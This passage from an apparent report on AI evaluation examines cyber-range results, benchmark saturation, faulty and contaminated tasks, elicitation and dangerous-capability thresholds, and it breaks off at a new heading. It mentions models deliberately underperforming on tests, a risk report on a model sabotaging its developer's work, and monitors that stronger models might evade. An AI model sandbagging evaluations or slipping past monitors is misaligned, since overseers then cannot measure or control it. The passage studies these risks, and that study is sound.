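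Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

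The gap between never succeeding and always succeeding is much wider than the gap on the original ExploitBench, which GPT-6 Astra had saturated. But testing skills separately explains only part of this difference, because OpenAI's fresh version of ExploitBench also uses separate tasks and showed a large gap between Astra and Sol.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists a good many caveats:

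- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection but no people or AI responding to the attack.
- One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons.
- The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' systems.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The last point matters most here because it shortened the chain AISI meant to test. The result is still strong evidence that these models can plan and carry out a long attack, but it doesn't show that they could do so unnoticed. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design, thinks it is possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

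Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, has also moved to open-ended attacks. It released a new benchmark in late June 2026, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a design in which a model faces a real system, such as a phone, a database or a web service, with its usual defences in place. Every model starts from the same position with the same goal, but nobody tells it where the weaknesses are, and often Irregular doesn't know either.

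Irregular therefore has to predict how hard each challenge is and correct the prediction after seeing how models perform. It also places markers in the system that show when a model has got partway, so failed runs are still informative. In the first evaluations, some models completed whole attacks, and others found real weaknesses without reaching the goal. Irregular's announcement gave no scores, so outsiders can't yet use it to compare models.

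Irregular's older benchmark, *CyScenarioBench*, does have scores. It tests models on entire attack scenarios, and Irregular reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or fix their own errors. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the share of runs each model completed: 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview, 36.7% for Mythos 5, and 0% for both Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

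By then, Cybench, a popular set of 40 separate challenges, had little room left to measure improvement. The best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, and Epoch AI says Mythos Preview essentially saturated the benchmark.

Irregular argues that testing tasks separately hides a model's failure to combine skills, and so underestimates risk. That doesn't follow, because a model that does well on separate tasks but can't combine the skills is less dangerous than its scores suggest. Separate tests underestimate risk when a model gets better at combining skills it already had.

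### Whether the parts predict the whole

Some researchers have directly studied how skills combine, in settings simple enough to check every step. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) used soft prompts, which are short blocks of learned numbers placed before a model's input to make it perform an operation without changing the model itself. One block, for example, moved the first digit of a number to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swapped each pair of neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328. A second set of blocks edited names and totals in records.

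The researchers trained each block separately and then asked for two operations in a row. In the record-editing tests, they kept only pairs in which each block worked at least 90% of the time alone. If the two were independent, they should have worked together at least 81% of the time. When the model had to do both operations in a single request, average accuracy was between 1.1% and 7.6%, depending on the model. When the researchers instead ran the first operation and gave the model its output for the second, accuracy was at least 99%.

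Success also depended on which blocks had trained together. On one model, blocks trained together had a median accuracy of 98.0% when combined. When the researchers replaced one block's partner with a separately trained block that performed the same operation and also worked well alone, the median fell to 12.7%. Blocks with equal scores were therefore not interchangeable, and testing each block alone would not have revealed this.

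*Skill Neologisms* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It taught a model two writing skills separately and then asked for short texts that used both. The model did well on both, although it had never trained on the pair. But *When Skills Fail to Compose* repeated that paper's digit experiments and found a failure that an average over both orders of the operations hides. Accuracy was 12.5% to 13.6% in one order and 44.0% to 89.8% in the other.

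In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave open models examples of simple tasks, then a task that combined the skills from those examples. The examples sometimes lowered performance on the combined task because the models struggled to recognise which skill belonged where.

These experiments show that a model's scores on separate skills are not enough to predict how well it combines them, at least for small models on artificial tasks. They don't show that the strongest models combine skills badly. An AI agent usually writes its intermediate results to a file or a screen and reads them back, which resembles the two-request condition that worked almost perfectly. The single-request failures are probably more relevant to work that needs two skills at once, such as deceiving someone in conversation while pursuing a technical goal.

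### Combinations across subjects, tools and people

Dangerous-capability tests and their thresholds mostly treat subjects such as biology and cyber separately. A model could stay below the threshold in two subjects and still seriously help someone who needs a moderate amount of both, which tests within one subject can't detect.

CyScenarioBench is a partial exception. In some of its scenarios, the model can try to manipulate simulated employees, who vary in how cautious they are. Other scenarios hide login details in recordings of meetings. A model may therefore need persuasion or speech recognition as well as hacking. Epoch AI found CyScenarioBench results in documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and confirmed with Irregular that the scores are comparable. So these developers run at least one test that combines subjects, although a single completion rate can't show which skill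 held a model back. None of them appears to have published a test that combines biology with cyber or persuasion.

Models also work with tools, people and other models. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model in isolation materially understates the risk, because the threat is increasingly the whole system of model, harness and tools. The consultancy has an interest in that conclusion because it sells cyber defence, but there is some support for it. David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios that the company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, after extra training and with help from human experts, though he was describing his own company's product. AISI is more cautious, but it also says that better software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve on its Zero Energy results. It did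 not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Teams of models are even harder for benchmarks to cover. Developers already use them for large projects, as Anthropic did for its C compiler, but Irregular says CyScenarioBench doesn't yet fully cover these teams.

### Choosing what to combine

An obvious objection to testing skills together is that nobody could test every combination. Twenty skills form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and more than a million combinations of any size, even if order is ignored. Each test can also take a long time to build, as AISI spent five months on Zero Energy.

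But developers don't need to test every combination of skills, because most serve no dangerous purpose. Irregular chooses its scenarios by studying real attacks. It identifies the decisions the attackers faced, draws them as a tree of possible routes, and builds a new environment around that tree. A developer could do the same for a few of the threats it worries about most. Running the tests is cheap compared with building them, since 12 runs of Zero Energy at the median price would cost about $2,000.

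AISI and Irregular now reduce the problem further by fixing the goal and leaving the route open. The model picks the combination itself, so one test covers every route that leads to the goal. Such a test can also reveal combinations its designers never considered. That is harder with a list drawn from past attacks, because people carried out most of those attacks and a model may find other routes easier.

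## What can a test still show once the best models pass it?

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of AISI's Zero Energy network in every run that finished, so the success rate can't show which is the better attacker, or whether a successor is far better than both.

### How to tell that a benchmark is saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies how common this problem is. It covers 60 text-only benchmarks, chosen mainly from developers' own reports and widely cited papers, and examines 14 properties that might affect how long a benchmark stays useful. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but still low, the benchmark has only stagnated, because a better model could pull ahead again.

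Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the amount of luck in the two scores:

standard error (SE) of a score = √(s × (1 − s) ÷ √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √(SE₁² + SE₅²)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here s is a model's score, n is the number of tasks, and s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores. If s₁ and s₅ are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

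SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, is a good example. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, Amin (2026) found that the top five models were 1.3 points apart in data up to March. The two standard errors combine to 11.9 points, so R is 0.11 and the index is 0.99. Amin also found the same five models 9.1 points apart on reasoning, so a tie on one benchmark can hide differences elsewhere. Some of that contrast is expected because Amin picked the five by their coding scores.

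Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, but that count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error formula divides by the number of tasks, but the researchers divide by its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. This treats a benchmark of 500 tasks as if it had about 22. If the top five models on SWE-bench Verified were five points apart, the saturation index would still be 0.85, compared with 0.02 using the full number of tasks. When the researchers tried the full number, the benchmarks kept almost the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

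The index also doesn't test the second half of the definition. It treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so scores on some of the 29 benchmarks may only have stagnated. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

The findings about what makes a benchmark last also need careful interpretation. Large benchmarks were less saturated, but partly because the formula for saturation depends on the standard error, which shrinks as tasks are added. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated (55% of those over five years old, against 43% of those under two), though the trend was not statistically significant. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than open-ended ones.

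The researchers also conclude that keeping the test data private doesn't prevent saturation. That is plausible, because models can get better at a task without memorising the answers. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much either way.

Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age, although the comparison is uncertain because the crowdsourced ones were older on average. The researchers cited ARC-AGI as one example of a lasting benchmark. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams have since passed 85% on the private test set of its second version, ARC-AGI-2. The winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Expert design may have delayed saturation in this case, but not for long.

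### How quickly a hard test becomes easy

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take an expert weeks. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 31% by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro soon afterwards. In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which matches solving 40 of the 41 problems Epoch AI now keeps private.

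The last jump is partly due to repairs Epoch AI made to the test in between, as well as to better models. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty, of which Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed seven. If every fault had blocked a right answer, no model could have scored above 62% on the old set. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would then mean that it had solved only about three fifths of the sound problems, so most of the improvement since then is probably real.

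*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) is a harder successor, made up of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check the proof, on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, and no model can have memorised solutions that did not exist when the problems were chosen. But nobody knows how many of the 68 can be solved on that budget, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

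Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% when ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, released it in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Less than six months after the release, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra on the standard harness. That harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.

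The 99.9% in OpenAI's release table comes from a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the second. The games were therefore still informative under the standard harness, even though they were saturated under the second. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% with the second harness.

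Even after a model solves almost everything, testers can measure how efficiently it does so. ARC Prize counts the actions a model takes and compares them with the median for people who completed the same level. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Action counts could still distinguish between two models that both complete every game, but they can't widen the range of skills tested. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not regard Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence.

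The common suites are changing in response. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own comparisons of AI models, now lists GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 2.1 as "legacy" tests. The company's current index uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 and HLE-Diamond. According to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, most of the graphs in OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 also show newer benchmarks, such as Agents' Last Exam and Vals Science Index. Replacing a benchmark makes the differences between current models visible again, but they can't be compared with older models unless someone runs those on the new test too.

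### When the ceiling is below 100%

Scores on a benchmark can also stop rising because some of the tasks are faulty. Suppose 50 of 500 tasks are impossible, perhaps because the answer key is wrong, and model A can solve 95% of the sound tasks and model B 99%.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 tasks sound | 95.0% | 99.0% | 4.0 points | 3.7 |
| 50 tasks impossible | 85.5% | 89.1% | 3.6 points | 1.7 |
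| The 50 found and removed | 95.0% | 99.0% | 4.0 points | 3.5 |

The last column uses the ordinary standard error and treats the two scores as independent. A gap usually has to exceed about two standard errors before people take it seriously, so the faulty tasks turn a clear difference into a doubtful one. They also make model A appear to fail only 1.3 times as often as model B, when it really fails five times as often.

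OpenAI found faults on a similar scale in SWE-bench Verified. It had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one particular solution. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name missing from the task description, so many correct programs would have failed. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description.

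The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a model had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If all 82 were impossible, an honest model could score at most about 84%, only three points above the record at the time.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later audited Pro too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, while a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. This probably explains why the release table for GPT-6 Astra contains no version of SWE-bench.

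Some of the faulty tasks can still be passed. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks could not be passed. To score 80.3%, even a model that solved every sound task must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones by the lower count, or 105 by the higher one. Some have tests so lax that an incomplete solution passes. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered it from training. A faulty benchmark can therefore accept bad work and reject good work, and the total score doesn't show how often each happened.

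A much larger audit suggests that faults are also common outside programming. Wang and colleagues, the team that drew benchmarks from five recent model releases, had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and minor ones in another 15.1%. Major faults were least common in mathematics (13.2%) and most common in tests of safety and alignment (42.2%). The team attributes the faults in safety tests mainly to complicated grading, such as using another AI model as the judge.

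When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed places in the rankings. Removing tasks that were merely difficult would also raise the average, so it matters how often the auditing model's findings are right. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed fixes for 21 faults. An audit with the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 of them, and 58% of all its findings matched the maintainers' list. Some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed. The audit is good evidence that faults are widespread, but the 25.7% figure is a rough estimate.

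### Scores that come from memory

Contamination has the opposite effect to an impossible task, since a model that has seen the answer can pass without the skill, even when the task is practically impossible for anyone else. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its staff had judged almost impossible to solve. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from the release notes of a later version of the program.

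OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. All three reproduced details they were very unlikely to produce by guessing. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced parts of a task and its solution from the task's identification number alone. The problems come from 12 well-known open-source projects, and many developers train on such code, so this could have happened without the three developers copying one another.

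These examples prove exposure, but they don't measure how much it raised the scores. Comparing public problems with similar ones that the developer has never seen gives a better estimate. FrontierMath allows such a comparison because OpenAI, which funded it, had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4 and to their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, the reverse of what contamination would produce. GPT-5.2 Pro had shown the same pattern, with 18% and 50%. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had all the problems but not all the solutions, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI had solutions and 42% of the rest. Neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant, and the groups may differ in difficulty, but the results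 give no strong reason to suspect that it had memorised the answers.

### A full score on a danger test

Dangerous-capability tests have the same ceilings, but developers use them to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, not to rank it against others. Most of these tests measure something an attacker would need but that isn't sufficient by itself, such as knowing why an experiment failed. If a thoroughly tested model does badly at something indispensable, the developer can rule out that kind of help. A model that does well may still lack something else an attacker needs, or it may be far more capable than an attacker would need.

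The number of tasks limits both conclusions. A model that fails all 40 tasks in a test could still have a success rate of up to 7% on similar tasks, at the usual 95% confidence. If the rate were 7% and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 40 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that passes all 40 has a success rate of at least 93% on such tasks, but its score doesn't show how it would do on harder ones. METR's time horizons have the same limit when a model can finish nearly all the longest tasks.

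Faults in ordinary benchmarks can affect these decisions too. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the benchmark as part of the work on the company's safety framework, in which software engineering was a key component of the Medium risk level for model autonomy. If faulty tasks limit legitimate scores to below a warning level, no model can legitimately reach that level, however capable it is.

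In 2025, developers began to add safeguards without first establishing that a model was dangerous. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. It had been able to rule this out for every earlier model. OpenAI took a similar step in July with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

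Under this rule, a developer adds safeguards once its tests can't show that a model is safe, instead of waiting for a test to show that it is dangerous. A saturated test is still useful, because a high score removes a reason for leaving the safeguards out.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical level in cybersecurity. By the model's release in September, OpenAI had concluded that it did. The experts found that Astra could break into hardened browsers, which was direct evidence that its perfect score on the saturated ExploitBench could not provide.

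A test in which models search real software for new weaknesses has no fixed maximum score, so a later model could find more than the current best. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. But the count makes a poor benchmark, because once Firefox's developers fix those flaws, new ones will be harder for the next model to find.

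Some developers have turned to their own staff to judge a model's ability to do AI research. Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the automated tests in this area, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Staff see the model attempt far more varied work than any benchmark contains. But 16 people is a small sample, they all work for the company whose decision depends on the answer, and another developer can't repeat the survey to check it.

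### Whether precaution is enough

Precaution works well when the same safeguards are adequate for any model beyond the threshold, because the developer then doesn't have to know how far beyond it the model is. If the safeguards prove unnecessary, they mainly burden legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the model refuses to answer. It may be reasonable to accept that burden to avoid a severe harm.

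A saturated test is less useful when the safeguards have to grow with the model's ability. A monitor that stops a moderately capable model from attacking a network might miss the methods of a much stronger one. To decide how strong the monitor must be, the developer needs to know how capable the model is, and a saturated test no longer measures that. OpenAI's ratings also have this limit. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical in cyber, the framework's highest level, so the rating can't show whether the newer model needs stronger protection.

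Precaution is also harder to apply when it would restrict the developer's own work. Refusing dangerous biology questions loses a company some customers, but treating a model as able to automate AI research could mean limiting its use inside the company and slowing the development of the next one. When Anthropic's biology tests could no longer rule out danger, it acted as if Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But when its tests could no longer settle whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI research threshold, it asked its employees and concluded that the model had not. It did take one precaution with Opus 4.6, which was to write a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

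## Do the gaps make models look weaker or stronger than they are?

When a test can no longer settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer needs to know whether the test is likely to overstate or understate the model's ability. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks do both, because a score reflects features of the test as well as the ability being tested.

Training can make a model look stronger than it is. A task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train on, and developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. Some software platforms run both benchmarks and this kind of training. A model may therefore score well because it has practised very similar tasks, even if it has never seen the test itself, and then do worse on less familiar work. Training for a score can also teach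 unhelpful habits, such as always guessing. Guessing improves the score on a multiple-choice medical exam, but a doctor who asks a model for advice needs to know when it is unsure. Real work also has vaguer instructions and less predictable surroundings than a benchmark.

Other features of benchmarks make a model look weaker. A tester with hundreds of tasks can't spend much on each one, which rules out projects like Anthropic's $20,000 compiler. A run may also end because of an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a request limit or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. Finally, benchmarks report average performance, which can be far below the best a model can do.

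### Higher scores without more finished work

Code that passes SWE-bench Verified's unit tests may still not satisfy a project's maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of the changes, 265 had passed the tests.

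The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with a 34% approval rate would get 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the automated grader's (standard error 2.7). Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of these changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem.

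METR's study is good evidence that a pass on SWE-bench Verified means less than it seems to, but it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so later models may also do better.

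Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied work that developers had chosen themselves. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Its users mostly switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro to Fable 5's 80.0%. Hua tracked the pull requests (proposed code changes) of 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension, along with those of a control group of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. If Fable 5 helped more than Opus 4.8, its users' results should have fallen during the suspension relative to the control group's.

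Hua also followed 1,208 developers through five model upgrades, comparing each developer's pull requests from the week before an upgrade with those from the week after, 15,442 pull requests in total. The table gives the main results. "Merged" means accepted into the project's code.

| Comparison | Measure | Change with the higher-scoring model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 available or suspended | share merged within 7 days | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
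| Five upgrades | share merged within 7 days | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Five upgrades | share failing an automated check | +0.3 points | −1.4 to +2.0 |
| Six upgrades | number merged per week | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |

None of these changes was statistically significant, although the newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. The suspension is the more convincing comparison because a government order, not the developers, determined when they switched. But only 27% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests named that model again after access returned, so the comparison understates any effect. For a pull request that actually used Fable 5, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

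The merge rate also had little room to rise, because developers already got 94.5% of their pull requests merged within a week before the upgrades. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, the developers who wrote them merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mainly shows that the developer was satisfied, and it would not reveal better code or time saved. The number of merges per week has no upper limit like this, but its interval still allows for a 10% increase, which many companies would pay for.

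Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, more than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. Developers in the study also showed no sign of giving the newer models harder tasks. If Hua is right, the extra points on SWE-bench Pro may reflect a real improvement on difficult problems that rarely come up in delegated work. The benchmark would then measure the models' ability accurately but poorly predict how useful they are.

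### What many attempts can add

People who want a better result can run a model again or try a different one. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times on each task in 16 benchmarks, then calculated how well someone could do with an oracle, an imaginary selector that always makes the best choice.

| What the oracle may choose from | Average accuracy on 16 benchmarks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
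|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the best single model does every task) | 82.4% | 40.8% |
| The most suitable model for each task | 88.8% | 49.0% |
| One finished answer from each of the 21 models | 91.7% | 57.4% |
| Ten finished answers from each model | 95.2% | 74.2% |

They had to correct the second row for luck. If two models are equally good at a task, one may still succeed six times out of ten and the other four, so picking the higher figure would overstate the benefit of choosing between them. The uncorrected figures were too high by 1.2% on average, so this bias doesn't explain much of the gain.

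The paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, exaggerates the result. The 82% is the average of the percentage reductions in errors on each benchmark. On one set of Python exercises, the error rate fell from 2.6% to zero, which counts as a 100% reduction. The average error rate across all 16 benchmarks fell by 73%, from 17.6% to 4.8%, so accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points. Fowler and colleagues also describe their comparison as cost-matched, but running every model ten times costs about 55 times as much as running the best model once.

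A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes a perfect selector, which checks answers for free and never makes a mistake, and nobody has one. On a multiple-choice exam, this assumption makes the result almost meaningless. With a perfect selector, the score on GPQA Diamond is 100%, but random guessing would almost certainly reach 100% too, given 210 attempts at each four-option question. All the researchers list an affiliation with Martian, which sells software for choosing between models, so they have an interest in showing that the choice matters.

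The Terminal-Bench result is more informative, because an agent can't guess its way through a long task at the command line. If the best model had had the same 40.8% chance of success on every task, ten independent runs would have solved over 99% of them. But on about a quarter of the tasks, all 21 models failed in all ten runs. Repeated runs help a great deal, but only on tasks that a model can sometimes solve.

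Later models suggest that such best-case results can give early warning of what a single model will be able to do. In the survey by Agarwal and Jain, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark. The versions and harnesses differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but one model seems to have done better than the whole group did in 210 attempts.

### Weak elicitation

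Elicitation is the prompting, tools, budget and training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, cites an observation by the testing organisation Apollo Research that models that fail without tools often succeed with better elicitation. It argues that a claim about a model's ability, without an explanation of the elicitation used, is only a claim about one test configuration.

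Token budget is the easiest part of elicitation to measure. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's cyber suite only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was around 22%, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

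Testers have reasons other than cost to keep token budgets small. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per attempt when it calculates time horizons for cyber tasks, so that it can compare new models with old ones. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes AISI's explanation that, without this limit, success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. But the limit also hides part of what the newest models can do.

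*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI-assisted hacking, concludes that a developer's evaluation gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because others may elicit more from it after release. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test. Most risk evaluations also tend to underestimate the worst case, because the worst behaviour testers produce is only a minimum. Testers can reduce this bias by removing a model's refusals, giving it better tools or making small changes to its weights. But no established method can show with high confidence how bad the worst case is.

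However, a score that is a lower bound on one ability can still overstate the danger a model poses. A virology exam, for example, may understate what a model knows but overstate how much the model helps a novice, as the results of the laboratory trial suggest.

### Typical performance and best performance

The evidence in both directions is compatible because some of it concerns a model's typical performance and some concerns its best. A model's value in everyday work depends mostly on its typical performance, since a user who has to check and repeat everything saves little time. The risk of a catastrophe can depend on the best result a determined person or agent can achieve, since one success may be enough.

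Suppose a model completes a task one time in ten. Hardly anyone would use it for routine work, but someone who can make 30 independent attempts has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). A benchmark would score the model at 10% on this task, which is fair for users who need it to work on the first attempt but greatly understates the chance of success for someone who can try many times.

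The second user has to be able to recognise a success and withstand the failures. A hacker comes close to having the perfect selector in the Capability Frontier, because an attack that works gives visible control of the target. A novice biologist may need weeks at the bench to find out whether advice was right. Best-case performance is therefore a better guide to some cyber risks than to biological ones, though even a hacker can't retry freely if the first failure alerts the defenders.

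Typical performance also matters for some severe risks, such as AI agents running a company's research without people. The company would need either reliable agents or a dependable way to pick out their good results, so the maintainers' rejections are a reason to think that coding scores overstate how close models are to doing this. The rejections matter less for cyberattacks, because code that is merely untidy still works.

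A single gap can make a model's usefulness look too high and its capability look too low. For example, most agent benchmarks leave people out of the test. The model looks more useful than it is because nobody reviews its finished work as a maintainer would. It also looks less capable than it would be with a determined person helping it past obstacles.

The App Store experiment by Kapoor and colleagues shows both effects. People stepped in mainly to clear obstacles unrelated to the agent's ability. For example, Apple blocks simulated clicks on its login confirmations, so a person had to handle them. A benchmark that allowed no help would have recorded a failure, while one that removed these obstacles and counted Apple's approval as a pass would have recorded a complete success.

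For a business that wants a good app, a pass would be too generous, because the app had obvious defects. For Apple, which has to prepare for a flood of automatically generated apps, a failure would be more misleading than a pass, because Apple approved the app and a spammer could handle the few manual steps. Setting up the agent took about eight hours of work and $50, but a spammer would have to do that only once. Building and submitting each app would then cost $25 in AI use, so even if Apple accepted only one in five, a spammer would spend about $125 per accepted app, plus account fees and the cost of checking on the review.

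One run can't show how often Apple would approve such apps or how quickly it would notice a spammer. Kapoor and colleagues still thought the risk was serious enough to warn Apple four weeks before publishing.

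## How does a shared gap change the odds that all developers err together?

When one developer misjudges a dangerous model, its competitors may still judge theirs correctly, build safeguards and warn others. That protection is weaker if all of them run tests with the same gap. A simple probability model can show how the loss of protection depends on the gap's effect on their estimates.

### The unilateralist's curse

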